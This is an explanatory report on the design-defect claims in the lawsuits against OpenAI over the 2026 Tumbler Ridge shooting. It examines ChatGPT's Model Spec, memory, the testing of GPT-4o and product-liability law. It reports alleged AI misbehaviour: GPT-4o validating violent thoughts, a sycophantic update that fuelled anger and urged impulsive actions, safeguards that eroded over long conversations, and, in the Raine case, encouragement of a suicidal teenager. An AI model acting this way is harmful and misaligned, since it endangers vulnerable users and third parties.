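# Design-defect claims against ChatGPT in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

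## The shooting, the ChatGPT accounts and the lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. She had used ChatGPT, the chatbot that the Californian company OpenAI makes and runs. Bereaved families, survivors, the local school district and the province have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California.

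Most of the news coverage of these lawsuits concerns OpenAI's decision, eight months before the attack, not to call the police about her. The families also allege that ChatGPT was a badly designed product, in roughly the way a car or a ladder can be, and that its design helped cause the attack. Lawyers call this a design-defect claim. No ruling on it had been reported by 6 December 2026, so almost everything the families assert about ChatGPT's design is still allegation.

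### The attack

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then took a long gun and a modified handgun to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant. Six of the eight people killed were children, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report, about two dozen other people were injured, and the shooting is among the deadliest in Canadian history.

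### Two accounts

The two sides broadly agree on what happened with ChatGPT. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated safety system flagged Van Rootselaar's account over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

The parties disagree about what happened inside OpenAI between flagging the account and closing it. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was gravely injured in the shooting, allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team read the conversations and urged management to notify the authorities. They say the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. They also fault OpenAI for doing nothing about the second account.

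The plaintiffs' filings differ on how many employees wanted to go to the police. In April the plaintiffs put the number at about twelve. By November, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), they were referring to two employees who had reviewed the account, thought there was a real danger that Van Rootselaar would seriously hurt someone, and advised the company to alert the Canadian authorities. The figures may be compatible, because two people could have done the review and a larger group could have joined the argument afterwards. No court has tested either number, so neither is an established fact.

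OpenAI says it considered the threat and concluded that it fell short of its threshold for notifying police. That does not directly contradict the plaintiffs, since a company can reach such a conclusion over its staff's objections. Tim Marple, who used to work in the OpenAI division that looks for threats, told NPR he was not surprised that the company failed to contact the authorities, and attributed its behaviour to "incompetence and greed". Marple is not involved in the lawsuits, and his opinion of how OpenAI behaves in general is weak evidence of what happened to this account.

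The week before the first federal suits, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement to the account it banned in June, and promised to work with all levels of government to prevent a repeat. On 28 April, the evening before the suits were filed, OpenAI published an explanation of its policies, saying that it notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its spokesperson told NPR the next day that the company had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools to help commit violence, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards, including how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress and connects people with local support.

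Altman apologised for OpenAI's silence towards the police. He did not concede that anything was wrong with ChatGPT's answers to Van Rootselaar, which are the subject of the design claims. The June 2025 flag is central to the complaint that OpenAI should have called the police, because that is when the company learned something. The flag matters to the design claims mainly as evidence of what OpenAI could foresee, since any defect in ChatGPT's design would have existed whether or not a system had flagged anything.

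### What the families are suing for

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money but the defendant can't be sent to prison. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to persuade a jury that her case is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The most common tort is negligence, which is harm caused by carelessness. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and that this lapse caused her a real injury. The claim fails if she cannot prove all three, so a careless company is not liable if it had no duty to her or if the injury would have happened anyway.

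Under strict product liability, a company that makes a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, even if the company took every sensible precaution. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Her claim must also concern a product, and it is far from obvious that a chatbot is one.

A ladder that leaves the factory with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, which is a fault in a single copy. If every ladder of that model tips over because the base is too narrow, the model has a design defect, which is a danger in the plan itself. Someone who falls from the narrow ladder can sue in strict liability, where the jury judges the ladder, or for negligent design, where the jury decides whether the designers took reasonable care. Plaintiffs commonly plead both, because a weakness in one claim does not necessarily defeat the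 other.

In *M.G. v. Altman* (No. 3:26-cv-03704), one of seven suits the families filed on 29 April, the complaint contains nine causes of action, or legal grounds for seeking a remedy. Only the sixth, for negligence, and the seventh, for strict liability, concern ChatGPT's design. A judge can dismiss some causes of action and let others proceed, so a headline that a court has "dismissed" or "allowed" a Tumbler Ridge suit may not show what happened to the design claims unless it is clear which causes of action the ruling covered.

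The April plaintiffs fault the design of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Gebala's lawyers call the attack "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices" in her complaint. They say OpenAI built the model to go along with users' violent thoughts when it should have challenged those thoughts or pointed users to help.

Design-defect suits against technology companies were new not long ago, but NPR reports that they are increasingly common against chatbot makers, social media companies and other platforms. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told NPR that in the past year people had begun to bring her group stories of harm from many companies' chatbots. The group had already helped represent the family of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. That case was in settlement talks in April.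 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects the idea that a chatbot is a defective product and sees the suits as an attempt to regulate speech, but he called the theories behind them "the new frontier of Internet law". Both he and Jain expect more such cases.

### From seven suits to forty-one

Families of people whom Van Rootselaar had killed or injured filed the first seven federal suits in the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that covers San Francisco. Their lead attorney was the American lawyer Jay Edelson.

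On 2 September, the Vancouver law firm Rice Parsons Leoni and Elliott announced thirty more lawsuits in the same court, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include school staff and people who were students there at the time (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*), as well as a principal (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). They were present at the shooting and survived, so the plaintiffs now include many people besides the bereaved and the gravely wounded.

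The next day David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that he said the company had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful. He also said the province meant to join the litigation, as long as this did not get in the families' way. This is one side's account of the negotiation, given by a politician who planned to oppose OpenAI in court.

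OpenAI responded to the lawsuits with motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case before the parties exchange evidence or go to trial. When the defendant argues that the complaint fails in law, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. In a 2026 child-abduction case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana warned that the facts in its background summary were "not necessarily objectively true" and that it was accepting them because a motion to dismiss required it to. Likewise, a ruling that dismisses the design claims against OpenAI or lets them proceed will not establish whether GPT-4o was safe or defective.

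OpenAI first sought dismissal on the ground that the suits belonged in a different court. By 18 September it had filed dozens of motions arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them, because the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools, and because the witnesses and records were there. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's.

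Three days later the province sued OpenAI in California. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province's main allegation repeats the families' claim that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement. The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which had just told the court that British Columbia's own institutions had a large stake in the cases being heard locally. The province's choice of California does not settle where the cases belong, because governments, like other plaintiffs, choose courts for tactical reasons.

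By November there were 41 suits, and the local school district was among the plaintiffs. Three filings that autumn carried the argument forward:

- On 29 October Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that OpenAI had a legal responsibility to act on its reviewers' warnings. Stacey relied on a California case under which psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, and contended that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for Van Rootselaar.
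- On 5 November the individual plaintiffs answered OpenAI on the choice of court. Nearly everyone who had reviewed the account, they said, worked in California.
- On 18 November OpenAI and Altman moved to dismiss all 41 suits on new grounds. They argued that the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, protects conversations with chatbots, that they had no duty to warn the police, and that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists.

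McIntyre calls Stacey's document only a "court filing". It came three weeks before the motion in which OpenAI made its point about psychotherapists, so it was probably a new or amended complaint and not a reply, though this is a guess from the dates. An amended complaint replaces the earlier one, so if Stacey or other plaintiffs have amended theirs, the judge may end up ruling on different wording from April's.

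Among OpenAI's November arguments, the free-speech argument threatens the design claims more than the argument that the company had no duty to call the police, because what the families call a defect consists largely of things ChatGPT wrote. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty to call the police, the ruling would badly damage the accusation that has dominated the news. It would still leave open whether GPT-4o was a defective product, because a manufacturer's responsibility for its design does not depend on any duty to report its customers.

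### The order to unseal the chats

While these motions were pending, the two sides disputed whether the public could read Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which run to thousands of messages. OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep the conversations under seal, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them.

Court records in the United States are normally open, and a party that wants to close them must give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that the defendants had not done so. She wrote that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" when press coverage had already made many of the conversations public. The magazine *Mother Jones* had published two articles about them that autumn.

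Corley was persuaded by none of OpenAI's three further reasons for sealing. OpenAI cited the continuing investigation by the RCMP, Canada's federal police, but the RCMP had not asked for sealing. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed the sealing, and in more than a month no person or body from British Columbia had come forward to assert a privacy interest. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but in Corley's view OpenAI failed to show that the statute applies to ChatGPT.

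Judge Corley ordered the documents released on 8 December with narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested. The main redaction covers passages with advice on making explosives or other weapons, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those passages under seal. Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to also redact possible sexual content involving a minor, for a reason that relates directly to the design claims. "A central issue in these cases", she wrote, is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged responses to requests for violent sexualised fantasies.

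Corley's sentence does not decide liability, and it includes the word "allegedly". But it puts ChatGPT's answers near the centre of the litigation, as the design claims require, alongside the question of who at OpenAI should have contacted whom. Before the ruling, the public knew about the conversations mainly from the plaintiffs' descriptions and journalists' unnamed sources. With the logs open, outsiders can compare the families' claims about GPT-4o with what it wrote, although some of the most serious passages, which concern weapons, may stay closed.

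## What the complaints say is wrong with ChatGPT's design

The design that the April plaintiffs attack is partly a trained model, partly OpenAI's written rules for that model, and partly the ordinary software around it, such as accounts and settings. In *M.G. v. Altman* the allegations run through paragraphs 41 to 57, with further passages at 11, 94, 128 to 130 and 141. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI:

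- dropped a categorical refusal of violent content in May 2024;
- told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users about their intent;
- put mass-shooting content in a weaker tier of its rules than copyrighted material;
- switched memory on by default;
- gave the chatbot human-like speech and a habit of agreeing with its users;
- compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o;
- ran an account system that let people return after it had closed their accounts.

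An outsider can check much of this against what OpenAI has published about its models. The allegations about testing and accounts are the hardest to check because most of the evidence is inside the company.

### From written rules to a model's answers

ChatGPT's replies are generated by a language model, not written by engineers. OpenAI first trains the model to predict text, using an enormous amount of it, and then adjusts the model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* explains that people rate the model's responses during training, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model to fit their preferences. The raters need instructions about what a good answer looks like.

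OpenAI published a first draft of such instructions, the Model Spec, on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the company's plan to give the document to the researchers and trainers who do this work. The Model Spec is therefore the nearest thing the public has to a blueprint of ChatGPT's behaviour. But a model follows its spec much less closely than a building follows its blueprint, and a trained model can break a rule even when the rule is sound.

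The dates are another difficulty for the plaintiffs. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Spec* (2024) that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although parts of it came from material already used in training. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's evolving Model Spec aims to guide the behavior of AI models* (2024) also reported that OpenAI had yet to put it into practice. Nobody outside the company can say which provisions, if any, shaped the GPT-4o released on 13 May. But OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o well into 2025, so a provision that came too late for the launch could have shaped a later version.

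### The rules on violence

The plaintiffs say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a categorical rule for violent content, under which ChatGPT refused any request on the topic, with one that has it judge each request by its context. Without a categorical rule, a persistent user can keep rewording a request until ChatGPT answers it.

OpenAI's old rule was probably narrower than the complaints suggest, and seems to have banned endorsing violence but not writing about it. Fortune (2023) described guidelines dated July 2022 under which ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for content that "promotes or glorifies violence". A murder scene in a crime novel doesn't have to do either. The same guidelines let ChatGPT describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made for terrorist attacks, as long as it did not argue for the attacks in its own voice.

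The plaintiffs have a better point about what replaced it. In a May 2024 draft, OpenAI announced six rules covering the law, hazardous information, creators' rights, privacy, material unsuitable for work, and the chain of command between OpenAI, developers and users. None mentions violence. The draft forbade the model to promote or facilitate illegal activity, which would cover helping to plan a murder, and it discouraged extreme gore. But no rule clearly replaced the ban on glorifying violence.

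OpenAI filled much of that gap nine months later. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 12 February requires the model to refuse when a user asks for help with illicit behaviour, including help improving a plan the user has already made. It also forbids content that praises or aids violent extremism. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom with guardrails still in place. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October kept the wording on illicit behaviour. OpenAI therefore made its written rules on violence firmer after it released GPT-4o and before its system flagged Van Rootselaar's account.

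One passage in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April helps the plaintiffs more than anything in the May 2024 draft. In it, OpenAI explains that a model can cause harm simply by following instructions, for example by "giving advice that helps the user carry out a violent act". The company called such cases particularly challenging because helping the user conflicts with preventing harm. OpenAI had therefore publicly described this kind of risk two months before the flag, which makes it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

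The complaint's comparison with copyright is weaker. In February 2025 OpenAI sorted disallowed content into three tiers:

- "Prohibited" content, which the model must never produce, consisted only of sexual material involving minors.
- "Restricted" content, which it could handle only when transforming text the user had supplied, included copyrighted work.
- "Sensitive" content, such as gore, was acceptable in suitable contexts, including creative ones.

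The rule against helping with crime appeared elsewhere, under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. A reader who saw only the headings could conclude that OpenAI had stricter rules for protecting song lyrics than for preventing massacres.

The contents of the tiers are evidence against that reading. The restricted tier also covers "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people, so a working plan for a school shooting belongs in the same tier as the lyrics. OpenAI also gave every rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The copyright rule and the rule on illicit behaviour both had "Platform" authority, so neither users nor outside developers could override them. By October 2025 OpenAI had labelled the rule on illicit behaviour "Root", its highest level.

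The contrast holds up better for conversations that stop short of planning. The restricted tier allows no exception for informational or historical purposes. There is no such barrier for a user who wants to discuss past school shootings or write violent fiction, so the model has to detect when interest has become preparation. The plaintiffs could also cite the May 2024 draft, where the rule on hazardous information covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI told the model to provide other information by default if it had reasonable uses or was easy to find online. But that draft had no tiers, and it listed illegal activity and copyright side by side as rules.

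### Assuming good intentions

ChatGPT cannot see who is typing, so it has to rely on the conversation, sometimes some stored information about the user, and what it can infer from these. A hunter, a novelist or a future killer might ask how a particular rifle works, and a model that refused all three would not help the hunter or the novelist.

OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec told the model to "assume best intentions", not to judge the user, and to keep any refusal to one sentence without preaching. The plaintiffs quote "assume best intentions" accurately, but OpenAI classed it as a default, which gives way to the rules, so the assumption of good faith did not entitle anyone to help with a crime. The February 2025 version limits the assumption further, to ambiguous requests with at least one acceptable reading.

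The instruction not to ask about intent comes from the February 2025 version, not the 2024 passage on good intentions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. For example, the model should refuse a user who wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy, but it should calculate the volume for a user who asks only for that. Asking the second user whether they mean to build a bomb counts as a violation.

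The complaint quotes the instruction's actual wording but overstates its scope. The instruction applies where intent is unclear. Once a user indicates an illicit purpose, the model must refuse even information it would give to someone else. The instruction also has a practical justification, though OpenAI does not state it there. A person planning an attack can lie, and asking about their intent would teach them which lie to tell.

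Paragraph 94 is an even looser reading of the text. It relies on an example in which a user writes, "I want to shoot someone." In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model suggests talking to someone trusted or seeking professional support, and offers further help. A flat refusal counts as a minor fault. In the reply marked as a violation, the model asks whether the user already has a gun or would like advice on getting one. That offer of advice makes the reply obviously unacceptable, but the complaint omits it. As a result, OpenAI seems to have forbidden the model to find out whether a would-be killer is armed, which a crisis counsellor might well ask.

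Even read in full, the example gives the plaintiffs some support. OpenAI preferred a sympathetic reply that keeps the conversation open to one that ends it, and the preferred reply does not object to shooting people. OpenAI's October 2025 version keeps the example.

The larger weakness of a rule based on stated intent is that people rarely state their intent and make their request in the same message. Somebody might describe a violent fantasy on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about firearms on Thursday. The rule then protects people only if the model connects the two messages. OpenAI's documents do not show how often GPT-4o made such connections, but the logs of Van Rootselaar's conversations may.

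OpenAI never expected the model to catch all misuse. When it acknowledged that advice to shopkeepers on preventing theft could also help thieves, OpenAI called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and noted that it could act against users' accounts. Under this approach, the model can answer more freely because a second system monitors for abuse. The allegation about returning users is a criticism of that second system.

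### Memory, a human manner and sycophancy

ChatGPT's memory feature saves details about a user and adds them to the text the model processes before it answers, without retraining the model. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature, at first for paying users, so that the model could also draw on past conversations. Users could turn memory off, but most people keep default settings.

The plaintiffs are concerned that when a person returns to the same grievance every night, memory lets the model continue from earlier conversations in a tone fitted to that person, so a fixation can grow stronger over months without a break. Memory could plausibly do harm this way, but it could also have prevented harm, since a model with access to a user's earlier violent fantasies has better grounds for refusing a later question. Whether memory made ChatGPT more dangerous depends on what the software saved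 and how the model used it. ChatGPT stores memories by account, so Van Rootselaar's second account presumably began without those from the first.

GPT-4o's speech is human-like. It writes in the first person, expresses sympathy, mirrors its user's tone and often ends with a question that invites a reply. In the GPT-4o system card, a safety report published in August 2024, OpenAI reported that during early testing it had seen people use language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model. It also warned that a system able to remember details about its user could encourage over-reliance. These passages support the plaintiffs' claims about what OpenAI knew, but much of the discussion concerns GPT-4o's spoken voice, so it applies only partly to users who type.

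The best-supported design allegation concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate its user. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. The company admitted that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's explanation shows how a design choice gets into a model. Training rewards some answers over others, and for this update the company added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests and user trials looked good, and the company released it. None of its pre-release tests measured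 sycophancy specifically. OpenAI also said that memory could make the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

This happened about ten weeks after OpenAI published a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic", under which the model exists to help users, not to "agree with them all the time". GPT-4o broke that rule because of how it was trained, so an argument over the wording of the Model Spec would not address the cause.

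OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update more than a month before it flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that GPT-4o was also dangerously agreeable before and after the update, and the withdrawal doesn't establish that. The episode does show that the tendency existed, that it could encourage anger, and that OpenAI knew about it by early May 2025.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking. OpenAI has denied designing it for that purpose. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, refers to a commitment to optimise the model's responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A published intention, restated a month after the attack, is weak evidence of what the company's training rewarded in 2025. Internal records of how OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o would be much better evidence.

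### The testing of GPT-4o

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs automated tests and asks people to try to make it misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut this work short to release GPT-4o. The allegation has some independent support. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

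According to the system card, more than a hundred outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, so part of the testing came after the public release in May. The card rates the model's risk as low for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action, and as medium for persuasion.

Even if the *Post*'s account is right, the shortened testing may have had little to do with Tumbler Ridge. The hurried tests concerned catastrophes such as biological weapons, so a longer round might not have shown how GPT-4o behaves towards a troubled teenager over thousands of messages. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI ran the wrong tests, and the sycophancy episode a year later supports that claim.

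### The second account

When OpenAI bans someone, it closes their account, but the person can open another with a new email address. To detect this, a company can look for the same phone number, payment card or device, or for conversations that resemble the old ones. Each method misses some banned users and locks out other people by mistake, so the company has to decide how strictly to screen.

Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the April complaints, says Van Rootselaar "continued the same conversations" on her second account. The statement comes from a page that invites potential clients to contact the firm, so it is an advocate's summary. The public does not know how she registered the second account, what OpenAI's software checked, or whether the automated system that flagged her first account also flagged the second.

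This allegation also differs from the others because it concerns the account system, which is conventional software separate from GPT-4o and does not affect what the model writes. Any defect in it would be a defect in ChatGPT as a complete service. That may help the plaintiffs, because a complaint about registration depends much less than the rest of their case on the content of ChatGPT's answers. But it overlaps with the separate accusation that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew about one dangerous person.

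### "It worked exactly as designed"

In paragraph 142 the plaintiffs write of ChatGPT, "It worked exactly as designed." They allege that ChatGPT answered Van Rootselaar as it would have answered anyone who wrote what she wrote, so the danger came from its design and not from a malfunction.

The sentence also rules out a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked rung in a single ladder. Chatbots hardly ever have this kind of defect, because a given version of GPT-4o uses the same trained model for everyone. Its answers vary in wording because the software picks each word partly at random, but the model's underlying tendencies are the same for all users.

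The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT's safeguards degraded, and they can cite OpenAI in support. In August 2025 the company wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. It gave the example of a model that first directs a suicidal user to a helpline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules.

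A likely reason is that the model processes the conversation again, or as much of it as fits, to write each reply. After hundreds of messages, most of that text is the user's own thoughts and the model's earlier, mostly agreeable replies. Both make the next reply more likely to echo the user and agree. If the company did its safety training mainly on short conversations, that training has less effect on long ones.

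The two allegations are compatible because a product's design is what the company built and sold, whatever its engineers intended. A car whose brakes fade on every long descent has a badly designed braking system, even though its designers wanted it to stop. If the safeguards wore away, OpenAI can say that ChatGPT did not do what the company wanted and that a sound design failed in unusual conditions. But if GPT-4o's safeguards faded in long conversations for all users, the fading was part of the design. OpenAI knew about it from August 2025 at the latest.

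The plaintiffs' stronger language about deliberate choices is harder to reconcile with the claim that ChatGPT's training lost its effect. OpenAI can hardly have chosen to have ChatGPT indulge violent users while also training it to resist them. Federal procedure rules let plaintiffs plead inconsistent versions of the facts, so this conflict is no reason to dismiss the claim, though a jury would probably want one consistent account.

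The conversation logs could show which explanation is closer to the truth. If ChatGPT resisted Van Rootselaar at first and then complied after weeks, that would suggest its safeguards weakened over time. If it complied from the beginning, its rules or training would be the better explanation. If it mostly refused or redirected her throughout, which is also possible, the claim would be much weaker either way.

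### From a suicide to a mass shooting

Edelson PC had used the same theory before. In August 2025 it sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC's summary of the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him specific instructions. The claims included design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

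The April complaints make much the same argument as the earlier Raine complaint, but about violence instead of suicide. The Raine complaint described ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed" and called Adam's death the predictable result of deliberate design choices. Gebala's lawyers later described the shooting in almost the same words. The Raine complaint also criticized ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and sycophancy, and OpenAI's hurried testing. In an amended version that October, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had also loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

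The substitution somewhat weakens the argument. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the model should not "change or quit the conversation" when users discuss mental health, so the Raines could point to an instruction to keep talking to a suicidal boy. OpenAI wrote no equivalent instruction about people planning to kill others, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to infer one from the presumption of good faith, the ban on asking about intent and the example about shooting someone. If Van Rootselaar discussed her own mental health with ChatGPT, as Judge Corley's order suggests, the mental-health passage may also apply to some of her conversations.

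Adam's death on 11 April 2025 also came two weeks before the sycophantic update. The firm's theory has therefore always depended on GPT-4o being too agreeable even without that update.

Edelson PC extended the theory beyond the user in steps. In December 2025 it sued for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son in Connecticut. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and confirmed his belief that his mother was a threat to him. Adams was not the user, but the conversations were about her. In March 2026 the firm sued Google, alleging that a man had attempted a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport under the influence of the Gemini chatbot. He later took his own life, so the person who died was again the user. Most of the Tumbler Ridge victims were not users of ChatGPT, and no one has shown that it had discussed them by name.

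Adam Raine was both the customer and the victim, so his parents could say that the product had harmed the person it was supposed to serve. Van Rootselaar was a customer who committed murder, which changed what the lawyers had to plead. Her victims had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and no message on her screen could have warned them. The failure-to-warn claim therefore became a claim that OpenAI failed to tell the police, and the June 2025 flag, which has no counterpart in the law firm's summary of *Raine*, became central to the case. The firm also added a claim for aiding and abetting, alleging that OpenAI assisted someone else's wrongdoing.

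The evidence also changed. The Raines could quote their son's conversations at length because they found them on his phone, but people shot by a stranger have no such access to her account. This is probably why the April plaintiffs relied so heavily on OpenAI's published rules, and why unsealing the logs matters more to them than it would have to the Raines.

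## Whether ChatGPT counts as a product

Strict liability applies only to products. If Judge Corley decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the families' seventh cause of action fails regardless of whether GPT-4o was dangerous. Their negligence claim could continue, because negligence also applies to services. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the "product" label brings a well-developed body of law, which some call "highly punitive".

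### What the law means by a product

American courts usually start from section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Personal property means movable things, not land or buildings. Other items, such as electricity, count as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible things. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

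The Restatement is influential but does not bind a court that has not adopted it. A federal judge applying California tort law has to follow the California Supreme Court. That court has not settled whether software is a product, so the judge would have to predict how it would rule.

OpenAI can use the definition to argue that ChatGPT is not a product. ChatGPT is intangible, and its users never possess the model. It looks like a service, because OpenAI's computers generate a new response to each message. Its output is also language, which courts have generally kept out of product law.

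Intangibility is probably the weakest of these objections, since electricity can be a product. The Restatement's commentary suggests that courts dealing with software might borrow from the law of sales, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. That distinction doesn't settle much for ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers the same model to hundreds of millions of people, but the model generates each answer for a single user.

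When a definition doesn't settle a question, judges often look at the rule's purpose. Strict product liability largely began in California, with Justice Roger Traynor of the state's Supreme Court. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a soft-drink bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Traynor argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay whether or not it had been negligent. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which favours extending product liability to social media, summarises his reasons. Manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot. They can also insure against injuries and treat the premiums as a cost of doing business, while an injured customer may face ruin.

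Traynor's view became law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head. Writing for the court this time, Traynor held that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, rather than injured people who are "powerless to protect themselves" (quoted in SCOCAblog).

These reasons fit ChatGPT fairly well. OpenAI can test a model before release, study how it behaves across millions of conversations and change it for all users at once, none of which a student at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School could do. But a newspaper publisher can also check its articles and buy insurance, and courts do not hold newspapers strictly liable for errors. So the policy reasons favour the families only if ChatGPT falls outside the protection courts give to ideas.

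### The mushroom guide

The leading case on that protection is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, decided in 1991 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Judge Corley's. Two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, became critically ill, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had distributed the book in the United States but had not written or edited it.

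The court separated the book as an object from the information in it. If the binding had contained a poison, the object would have been defective. The readers were complaining about the information, and the judges refused to apply strict liability to information. They thought the threat of liability without fault could discourage people from publishing ideas and theories.

The plaintiffs had relied on earlier cases that treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software might be another such tool when it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

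This remark is the families' best support in *Winter*, but it is weak. The case did not involve software, so the remark was not part of what the court decided, and the judges said only "may". In 1991 they were almost certainly not thinking of a program that writes paragraphs of advice. Although a navigation program that gives a pilot the wrong altitude is easy to compare with a compass, a program that discusses a teenager's grievances with her has more in common with the book.

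The wording also creates a small problem for the plaintiffs, who allege in paragraph 142 that ChatGPT "worked exactly as designed". If so, it did not fail to yield the intended result. The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to refuse help with violence, as its published rules say, and that it did not refuse. That argument fits *Winter* better, as well as their allegation that the safeguards weakened in long conversations.

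Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, applied the same distinction to a school shooting in *James v. Meow Media* (2002). Michael Carneal, a 14-year-old, had killed three students at Heath High School in Kentucky in 1997. Their parents sued the makers of violent video games, a film and several websites that he had used. The court held that the ideas and images in this material were not products, even if the cartridges and cassettes that carried them might be.

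According to McIntyre, OpenAI argued to Judge Corley in its November motion that conversations with ChatGPT deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. OpenAI made this comparison to support its free-speech defence, but it would also help the company argue under *Winter* and *James* that ChatGPT is not a product.

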